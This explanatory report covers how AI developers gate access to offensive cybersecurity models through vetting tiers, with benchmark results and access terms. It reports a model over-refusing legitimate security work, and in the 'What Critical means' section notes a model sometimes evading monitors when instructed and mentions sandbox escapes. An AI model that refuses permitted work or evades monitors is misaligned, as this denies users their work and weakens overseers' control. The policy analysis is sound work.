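# Governing access to offensive AI systems built for defensive testing

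## What are these systems, and why does access to them need rules?

Offensive AI models find security flaws in software and build working attacks to show that the flaws are real. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered such models to selected security teams, who want to fix software before criminals or hostile governments break into it. Attackers could use the same models with hardly any change, so the developers require an application and identity checks for access to the most permissive versions. People disagree about how strict those checks should be and how long they should last.

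### A flaw and its exploit

Suppose a clinic's online booking program asks each patient for a name. The programmer set aside memory for fifty characters but forgot to make the program check that the name fits. When someone types sixty, the last ten overwrite the neighbouring memory and the program crashes.

The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone do what the system should forbid. So far it is only a nuisance. But the neighbouring memory may hold information that controls what the program does next, and someone who chose the extra characters carefully might make the program run their own instructions and copy every patient's file. An *exploit* is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability to do what the system should forbid. Turning a crash into an exploit is often a long process, because the exploit has to get round each of the system's defences. Operating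 systems, for instance, shuffle the locations of things in memory so that an intruder cannot predict where anything is.

The missing check is a *zero-day* as long as nobody who could repair the program knows of it (security people also use the word for the exploit). Once the maker discloses it, usually along with a patch (a corrected version of the program), it becomes a *known flaw*, or n-day. Known flaws continue to do harm because many clinics will be slow to install the patch, and intruders can learn from the announcement what to look for.

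Suppose the clinic hires specialists to attack it and report its weaknesses, which is called *red teaming*. The clinic's permission covers only an *authorised scope*, which might include the booking server but exclude the live patient records and the payment company whose computers connect to the server. Running an exploit within that scope is a paid service, but running the same code against the payment company is a crime. The two uses can't be distinguished from the code alone, so a model that receives a request for it needs reliable information about who is asking and what they have permission to touch.

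### From reading code to writing a patch

A model examines the booking program much as a human researcher would. It reads the source code and finds where the program puts names into a fixed-size space. It hypothesizes that a long name will overrun the space and tests this on a private copy of the program. If the copy crashes, the model repeats the test and traces the crash to the missing check, which confirms the flaw. Then, as proof, it tries to build an exploit that uses the private copy to open a file the booking program should never be able to open. Finally, it proposes a patch and reruns the exploit to confirm that it now fails.

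OpenAI followed nearly this order when it searched for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs many of the world's servers. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, OpenAI's November 2026 account of the search, describes how AI agents found flaws, validated them, assessed whether each was exploitable, and then generated patches.

An attacker wants all of these steps except the patch. Even the patch is of some use once it is public, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find where the vulnerability was.

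Giving everybody a model that finds and fixes flaws but builds no exploits would still help attackers who already know how to write exploits a good deal, and it would withhold proof that defenders often need. Anthropic has partly taken this approach. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the public model, Fable 5.1, will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, while its safeguards block riskier requests. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) points out that exploits help defenders judge how severe a flaw is, decide what to patch first and check that a defence works, while also lowering the expertise that an attacker needs. For example, OpenAI's model showed that 30 issues already on record in the Firefox browser were more severe than earlier reports had suggested, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber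 to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Without exploits, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, might have left those issues for later.

### Four kinds of system

Developers have produced offensive models in different ways. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a general-purpose model that is also very good at offensive security work. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave it to selected partners so that the software industry would have time to prepare. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) thought this decision was justified.

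Anthropic has since made this a regular arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology; organisations can apply for Mythos, where the safeguards are looser. Anthropic is therefore restricting access to looser safeguards rather than to a separate hacking model. Any company with a good enough general model also has an offensive model, whether or not it meant to build one.

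GPT-5.5-Cyber differs from the public GPT-5.5 mostly in which requests it refuses. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced the May preview as "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks", and OpenAI did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. In the announcement's worked example, a user asks for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers, among other things, to write a scanner for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with the settings for vetted users writes the exploit, plus a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When the user then asks for an attack on a live target, the version for vetted users refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and tries it on a test service. The underlying skill may be much the same in all of these responses,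 which differ because OpenAI trusts some users more than others.

(The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which followed in June, did score a little above GPT-5.5 on CyberGym, a test of reproducing real vulnerabilities: 85.6% against 81.8%, by the figures in Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The description as merely more permissive fits the preview best.)

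OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber for skill as well as willingness, as it had begun to do in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the earlier model's training aimed to improve exploit development. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is a specially trained version of the general model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* also advertises training to stay within the scope that researchers set.

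It is less clear how much the special training adds. OpenAI maintains that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", a line that *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) singles out as pointed. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security company, found the two models broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber did better. If Irregular is right, the general model already had most of the offensive skill, and rules that cover only products with "cyber" in the name would miss it.

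Google's Big Sleep is a tool built around a model. Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero team, which hunts for zero-days, gave a Gemini model the equipment a human researcher uses: a way to browse code, a place to run test programs and a debugger for watching a program as it runs. In 2024 Big Sleep found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, before the faulty code reached an official release. OpenAI's Linux pipeline is the same kind of tool. Other people can build tools like these around any capable model they can access, so controlling the tool alone doesn't achieve much.

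### What the current systems can do

In the Linux search, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 kernel vulnerabilities and developed working exploits for 948 of them, according to OpenAI figures relayed by Bot Mutiny. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 in July with the same surrounding tools, which suggests that the improvement came from the model. Of the 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. The exploits included at least ten techniques that nobody had described before, according to an Axios report relayed by Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

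The headline figure does not show that each exploit works only for someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. The exploit gives that person complete control of the machine. An outsider would first need another way in, such as a stolen password or a second flaw.

The cost of finding these vulnerabilities may matter more than their number. The whole run cost about $1.2 million in computing charges. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) leads with the cost per vulnerability, roughly $1,280. At that price, a small criminal group could afford a zero-day with a working exploit if it could get access to the model.

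In Firefox, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had already scanned nearly 6,000 files of the browser's code early in 2026 and found 22 confirmed security flaws, and that Mythos Preview then found 271. Some of the 81 may be in newer code, but the sequence suggests that fixing the flaws one model finds gives only partial protection against the next model. Accounts of the repairs differ. Johnson wrote that the owners had patched everything OpenAI reported, while Riley wrote that Mozilla had shipped fixes for many of the Firefox flaws.

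Counts like these depend on how hard somebody looked and where. Benchmarks allow a fairer comparison, and the most informative one for exploits is ExploitGym, which academic researchers designed with help from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Wang and colleagues collected 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and in the Linux kernel. For each one, the AI agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has to turn that input into an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have. To prove that it succeeded, the agent must read a secret value, or flag, that is accessible only with those privileges. Because the agent might reach the flag through an easier vulnerability, a second AI agent checks the record of the attempt to confirm that it used the intended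 one.

In the main experiments the researchers switched off the standard defences of the target software and the models' own misuse safeguards, and gave each attempt two hours:

| Model | Solved, of 898 | Ordinary programs (520) | Browser engine (185) | Linux kernel (193) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
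| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

With the standard defences back on, success rates dropped substantially but not to zero. The paper dates from May 2026, and the scores have since climbed. GPT-6 Cyber reached 48.5% in OpenAI's own testing, against 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. These percentages can't safely be compared with the figures in the table, or with those in OpenAI's other announcements. In June OpenAI reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, higher than the later figure for the newer GPT-5.6 Cyber, so the company has probably changed the time limit or some other setting. The comparison between GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-5.6 Cyber is safer because both figures come from the same announcement.

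For the Claude models, the clearest published contrast is older. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to turn flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway on 29 more, according to the passage Willison quotes. (These are successful attempts, not 181 different flaws.) By September, Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests and substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on ExploitGym, the Firefox test and nearly all the others. The current version, from November, is Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a further improvement in finding vulnerabilities.

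Google is harder to rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro had only 12 successes, but it is well behind Gemini 4 Argon, which Google now offers to vetted defenders without its cyber guardrails, according to Shao. The older model's score is therefore a poor guide to the capabilities those defenders now have.

Much of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell, but some comes from outside them. Willison quotes two software maintainers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, described a sudden change early in 2026 from worthless AI-written bug reports to real ones. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, was spending hours a day on reports that were often very good. Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware without planting any flaws. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found and exploited several zero-days but left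 most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category, "Elite".

That last result is slightly at odds with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that the rating means the model, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them across multiple well-protected systems without a human directing each step. As Riley noted, neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges, but "well-protected" presumably covers a good deal of software that is less than "fully hardened", and most organisations run such software.

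Mozilla's engineers said they had seen no bug from Mythos Preview that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. This is reassuring about the kind of flaw the model finds, but not about how many it can find. The scarcity of elite researchers has long protected everyone else. In July, OpenAI argued for broad access to GPT-5.6 partly by saying that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but warned that this advantage for defenders might narrow. Four months later, GPT-6 Cyber was building exploits for more than half of the Linux flaws it could reproduce. It did this in a laboratory, not against a defended company, but the result still weakens the argument for broad access.

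### Copies and accounts

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its *weights*. Anyone with a copy can run the model unmonitored on their own machines and retrain it to stop refusing requests. With *hosted access*, the file stays on servers that belong to the developer or a cloud company, and users send requests over the internet. The host can log, limit or block those requests and close accounts. OpenAI, for example, by default accepts programmed requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from networks it has approved. A user may still lie, or a thief may take over an approved account, but the host can cut that person off, whereas nobody can recall a copied file. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and as these *open-weight models* improve, restrictions on the leading hosted models become less useful.

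A developer with a model of this sort has to decide who may use it and for what work, how to guard it, and when to release it more widely. Guarding it means protecting the weights and approved users' accounts, and keeping users and the model within the authorised scope. These decisions conflict because each approved user adds an account that could be stolen, but delaying wider release leaves some hospitals and volunteer programmers without a tool that would have found a missing length check in their code.

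## Who can use these systems today, and on what terms?

Anthropic and OpenAI both let vetted outsiders use their strongest offensive models. In April 2026 the two companies differed considerably on how many outsiders to admit. By December their programmes looked similar, but the differences in their terms would matter a good deal to a volunteer programmer or a small testing firm.

### Differential access

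Such programmes are based on *differential access*, which means shaping who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. A 2025 framework turned this idea into a procedure developers could follow, with three approaches to choose from.

*Promote access* means spreading the capability widely, perhaps by publishing the weights or subsidising users. This suits models that add little to what anyone can already download. *Manage access* means giving vetted defenders more than the public gets, which requires identity checks and technical controls on what each user can do. *Deny by default* means keeping the capability from everyone except a select few. It suits models that would, for example, give a criminal gang the powers of a national intelligence service. Even then, the developer should look for ways to help other defenders, such as running the model on their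 behalf. Shutting out all defenders risks an *offensive overhang*, in which hostile states build or steal similar models and the people defending against them have never used one.

The choice depends first on the model, which the developer rates on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Level 0 means no cybersecurity skill, level 3 matches a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and level 6 matches a well-resourced nation state. A model's overall level is its highest score in any area, so a model at level 2 for covering its tracks and level 5 for building exploits is a level 5 model. The developer also has to allow for tools that other people might build around the model, because a cheap set of them can raise its level.

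A defender's *maturity* is its ability to use the model well and keep it secure. Its *criticality* is how much harm a successful attack on it would cause. In general, defenders must be more mature to get access to more capable models.

Water utilities, schools and hospitals need help most because they are attractive targets with little security expertise, but that lack of expertise also makes them the least likely to qualify under this rule. To address this, the framework favours defenders whose work protects other people, such as software makers and security companies, and reaches everyone else through them.

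Its four sample schemes show how that might work. An accelerator would give early access and money to many companies building security products for critical infrastructure. An authorisation scheme would let many independent researchers generate exploits, under monitoring, to improve open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse, often maintained by volunteers). A rapid response force would be a much smaller, trusted group of the most important software and security companies, working on flaws together. For the most dangerous models, the owner, possibly a government, would keep the model to itself and offer attacks as a service, testing other organisations the way a hostile state would.

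Suppose a developer has a model with the skills of a human expert and has decided to manage access to it. A browser maker belongs in the top tier. It has a large security team, a flaw in its product exposes millions of people, and one patch can protect nearly all of them. It would get the model with minimal safeguards. (Its accounts are also the ones that foreign spies would most like to steal.)

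A penetration-testing firm, which attacks its clients' systems with their permission, fits the middle tier because it is skilled but few people depend on its own systems. It could have the model write an exploit to prove that a flaw exists, but not plan a whole campaign against a particular target, even though clients may hire it to do that.

Open-source maintainers are harder to categorise. One volunteer may maintain code that thousands of companies build on, which makes her critical, but she has no security staff and may be working in her spare time. The authorisation scheme for researchers would probably suit her best.

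A hospital would get only the public version, even though an attack on it could kill patients. Its small IT department would make little use of an exploit builder and might well fail to keep its login secure. The hospital would gain more from the products that come out of the accelerator, or from a government team that ran the strongest model against its network and gave it a list of fixes. A large hospital group with its own red team would be placed differently, so these placements require considerable judgement.

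### Anthropic: from fifty partners to three tiers

Anthropic's initial access terms were among the stricter ones. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced access to Mythos Preview for eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom; the security and networking firms CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco; and Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

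Anthropic chose this arrangement because it considered the problem urgent. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic also expected other developers, some of them possibly less careful, to have similar models before long. The arrangement resembles the framework's rapid response force, with members chosen almost entirely for how widely their software is used.

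A small group of partners helps other organisations only if it shares its findings. At first the partners could not share what they learned about threats with others exposed to the same flaws. Anthropic reversed that position on 18 May, according to *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026).

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including some in industries that the first group had mostly lacked, such as power, water and health care. Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet security requirements before getting the model.

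In the same post, Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. But it said it could not yet release them to everyone, because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards that were both strong and precise enough.

Later that month, Anthropic nevertheless released a model of this class to the public, as Fable 5, and kept the less restricted version, Mythos 5, for approved organisations. It seems to have managed this largely by blocking cyber requests broadly, which is much easier than telling a defender from an attacker. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its public models are conservative and "block most cyber work", and the company is still trying to reduce the number of harmless requests they stop. The public models will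 still review code and patch known issues, but a professional who needs more has to apply.

In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's findings to customers without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the model had been added to Claude Security, a product that scans an organisation's code and suggests patches. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* described the product as a public beta for customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, users get only certain outputs, such as the vulnerability or the patch, and the model refuses requests to carry out an attack. A person has to approve each fix. A list of unpatched flaws would still be useful to an attacker,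 but for a hospital or a bank with ordinary programmers, this arrangement is probably better than access to the model itself.

The present arrangement dates from 6 October. Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then loosened the safeguards only on less capable models, into three tiers that all include Mythos:

- *Defense Access* covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether reported flaws are real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
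- *Red Team Access* adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development, for organisations whose testers do this as their main work.
- *Specialized Access* is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks that move money between banks. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

The checks get stricter with each level of access. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and declares that its staff sign in with more than a password. For Red Team Access, it must also run background checks and use devices it controls. A testing firm must show one professional credential in its own name, such as a recent credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without such a credential can qualify if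 it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", according to the help page for its *Cyber Verification Program*.

Some activities are off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and physical damage. These bans apply even to people with permission to test a power grid.

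The price has fallen too. After their free credits ran out, Glasswing members were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 and $40 for the newer model. Cost is a smaller obstacle for an approved small firm than it would have been in the spring.

### OpenAI: broad access, with the strongest models held back

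OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 to reduce refusals for verified users. In April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could also examine compiled programs without their source code. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* described OpenAI's pitch as broader access for verified defenders, in contrast to a tool for a small group of major companies.

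In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, its line of security products. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”* reports that the core of the line was the three levels of access to GPT-5.5 that produced such different answers to the request about React. In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced testing.

Blue and Red differ more than their descriptions suggest. A screening system around an OpenAI model may block a request, or the model itself may refuse because OpenAI trained it to. When the tiers launched, Blue removed the screening but left the trained refusals in place. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

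OpenAI measured the effect with a set of advanced requests, such as ones for getting past a login or chaining several exploits together. These are the shares that each model completed:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

In the test, Blue was hardly better than having no approval at all for building exploits. It may help a great deal with incident response or code review, which the test did not cover.

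The gap has changed since then, partly to the disadvantage of individuals. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and within days to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version does defensive tasks, but Campus Technology noted that OpenAI did not make all of Astra's cybersecurity capabilities equally accessible. Someone with Blue alone gets Astra with the standard safeguards. By late November, users needed Red to get fewer refusals from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI's help page gave individuals no way to apply for Red. Blue members could get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna instead. OpenAI is working on bringing the less restricted version of Astra to Blue.

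A Red organisation needs separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI started with a small number of customers because of the harm the model could do if misused, as Shao reported.

The two companies have therefore partly swapped places. Anthropic, which began with about fifty organisations, now lets an approved individual use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work. OpenAI, which began by promising breadth, keeps the looser versions of its best models for organisations. (A tier's name doesn't show how often the model will refuse in practice, so Anthropic's offer could turn out to be less generous than it looks.)

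Google's offer of Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders makes a third such programme.

### The terms side by side

Liu, a blogger who applied to Anthropic's programme after enrolling in OpenAI's, called the two similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. The table gives the main terms as of late November.

| Tier | Who may apply | Identity and security checks | Models with looser safeguards | Permitted work | Data retention |
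|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration; sign-in with more than a password | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Incident response, malware analysis, validating flaws | Required, with exemptions for some organisations |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations; up to 75 users | As above, plus background checks, controlled devices and proof of testing work | Same | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Same |
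| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations; up to 25 users | As above, plus review with the US government | Same | Authorised attacks on critical systems | Same |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | For individuals: identity check, paid plan, physical security key. For organisations: company-level review | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Normal rules; approval does not bring zero retention |
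| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Company-level review | General models up to GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-5.6-Cyber | Advanced authorised testing, vulnerability research | Same |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Red organisations | Separate approval and a verified security set-up | GPT-6 Cyber | As for Red | Zero retention only with an extra safety system |

Data retention means the company keeps records of what users ask and what the model answers, so that its staff can look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described Anthropic's offer as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without their filters. Data retention may be the hardest term to accept for a firm that has promised its clients confidentiality.

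The four defenders from the earlier example now have real options. Anthropic is moving Google, Apple and Microsoft to its top tier because all three make browsers and were Glasswing launch partners. This closely matches the framework.

A penetration-testing firm can apply for Red Team Access, but that covers only work on its own systems. To use Claude for clients, it needs separate approval for each service it sells, and the clients may never prompt the model or see its raw output. OpenAI permits tests on other people's systems with their explicit permission, but it bars the use of Daybreak for customer-facing work and sends companies that want to do such work to a partner programme. It is not obvious whether an ordinary paid penetration test counts as customer-facing work.

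The maintainer can get Defense Access with her passport, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. If she would rather not do the security research herself, she can sign up for OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects with Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic (2026) launched it on 8 October, together with a programme that sends models and engineers to the people who protect power, water and transport systems.

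The hospital has better access than the framework suggests. It can apply for Defense Access, which Anthropic recommends for most operators of critical infrastructure, or buy Claude Security. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Some of that sum is access to OpenAI's own products, which costs OpenAI less than the list price. The training and support may matter more than the subsidised access to a hospital whose IT staff have never read an exploit.

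### What "Critical" means

OpenAI decides how to protect a model partly by rating its cybersecurity skill against two thresholds. A model at *High* could strengthen existing routes to severe harm, while one at *Critical* could open new ones. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

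OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model rated High. For a Critical model, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. That makes sense because a model this capable could do damage if someone stole it from the laboratory or it misbehaved in a test. A group of OpenAI's safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection. The company's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

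OpenAI first applied these rules to Astra. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. It tightened the isolation of its test environments, added protection for the weights, began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new standard. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

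Four weeks later OpenAI confirmed the rating and released Astra to the public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) justified the release chiefly by citing better resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), stricter refusals for users the company had flagged as risky, and automatic monitoring whenever the model uses tools. It also reported that Astra's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to its behaviour than the previous model's, and that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers instructed it to.

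OpenAI can release a model rated Critical to anyone once its leadership judges that the extra work required by the rating is sufficient. The evidence on capability is fairly good. Irregular, testing in cooperation with OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, while its predecessor solved 34. The standard for judging the extra work, "sufficiently", is much looser, and the people who apply it work for the company that wants to sell the model.

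### A small circle or a large one

The case for limiting access to a small group was strong in the spring. When a browser maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, whether or not they have access to Mythos. A fifty-first organisation adds less protection than the first, and its accounts are one more thing to steal. Anthropic also said it lacked the safeguards for a wider release.

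The case for giving many defenders access is that a browser maker can't do all the defensive work, such as checking a hospital's own network, investigating a break-in at a water company or repairing an obscure software library that no launch partner uses. OpenAI argued in August that broad access for defenders was crucial despite the added risk of misuse. Anthropic had accepted much of this argument in June, when it wrote of hundreds of thousands of users, so by then the two companies disagreed more about when to broaden access than about whether to do so.

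Timing still matters to defenders waiting for access and to those whose access is limited. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Approval did not always solve the problem. Security researchers told OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model meant for them, kept refusing legitimate work. OpenAI's own figures support the complaint, showing that the model refused more than four in ten advanced requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber largely fixed this for Red organisations, but individuals cannot apply to use it.

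Independent researchers have perhaps the strongest complaint, because neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that allows exploit development, however good their record. The companies can reply that a firm has more to lose than a person does, and that it can run background checks and control its staff's computers. That is reasonable as a general rule, but the rule treats a well-known researcher with twenty years of published work as a greater risk than a year-old firm with two certificates. The companies could, with little added burden, let individuals with a strong public record apply in exchange for tighter monitoring. OpenAI already makes some exceptions, but nobody can apply for one.

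Small security firms face a commercial problem as well. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were Glasswing launch partners, and Axios also named all three among the companies that may build OpenAI's models into their products and services. They sell security to the same customers as many smaller competitors, who had no access to Mythos for months. The 2025 framework warned that badly designed access tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders and even lead to lawsuits. Anthropic's route for firms without credentials narrows the gap, but reviews for Red Team Access, which should take two weeks, are running late because of high demand. The delay doesn't affect large partners that already have access.

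Open-source maintainers mostly lack time. Anthropic acknowledged in October that they face severe resource shortages and that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. A better model can make things worse for maintainers if it only adds to the reports they have to handle. Money and finished patches help more, which is why Anthropic announced a $35 million fund in August. Projects can apply for help with fixing flaws and setting up regular security reviews, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*. The fund is almost nine times the size of the April donations, but it is still small relative to the amount of software that depends on unpaid work.

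Defenders outside the United States have the least control over their access. Most of the first Glasswing partners were American companies. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, and Anthropic said it intended to go much further. But a European power company that wants Specialized Access must accept a review involving the US government. In June, a US export-control order also required Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI tells people in the excluded regions that they can still use ChatGPT. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that it should not rely on either programme alone for its national defences.

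Applicants who think a decision is wrong have little recourse. Anthropic lets them try again after seven days with better evidence. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a failed identity check or explain why it failed. This autumn a technical fault in OpenAI's verification process led the company to remove access from some individual Blue members. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. A company guarding a dangerous model has good reason not to tell impostors which check they failed, but less reason to make honest users reapply because of its own mistake. An independent reviewer could hear such cases without revealing the checks.

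## How are approved users and the models kept within authorised limits?

After a developer approves a user, the user may still use the model to attack somebody else's systems, or the model may attack systems it wasn't told to. These risks need different controls. A company can set up its network so that the model can't reach anything outside the test, but this doesn't protect against a dishonest company, which would set up the network to allow its attacks.

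### One request, from account to suspension

Suppose a hospital group has access to Daybreak Red, OpenAI's tier for advanced testing. Its red team wants to attack the group's own booking server, which exchanges data with a payment company that has not authorised any testing. A tester asks the model to build an exploit and run it.

The request has to come from an approved account. OpenAI uses identity and sign-in checks to establish which organisation is answerable for the account. These checks don't show what the tester intends, and they can't distinguish the tester from a thief using the same login.

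Approval alone doesn't loosen any safeguards. Under OpenAI's rules, someone in charge at the hospital group must switch Daybreak on for particular staff or for a particular project (a separately managed stream of requests with its own keys), and the tester must then switch it on for the request. These switches keep the permissive model away from other staff and from other uses, such as a chatbot for patients. They also create a record that somebody deliberately asked for fewer refusals, but they don't show which server the tester intends to test.

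To keep use within authorised limits, OpenAI relies mostly on the customer's word. Customers make legal attestations, and the rules hold them responsible for staying within the approved scope. A false attestation gives OpenAI grounds to act later, but OpenAI can't tell it from an honest one when the request arrives.

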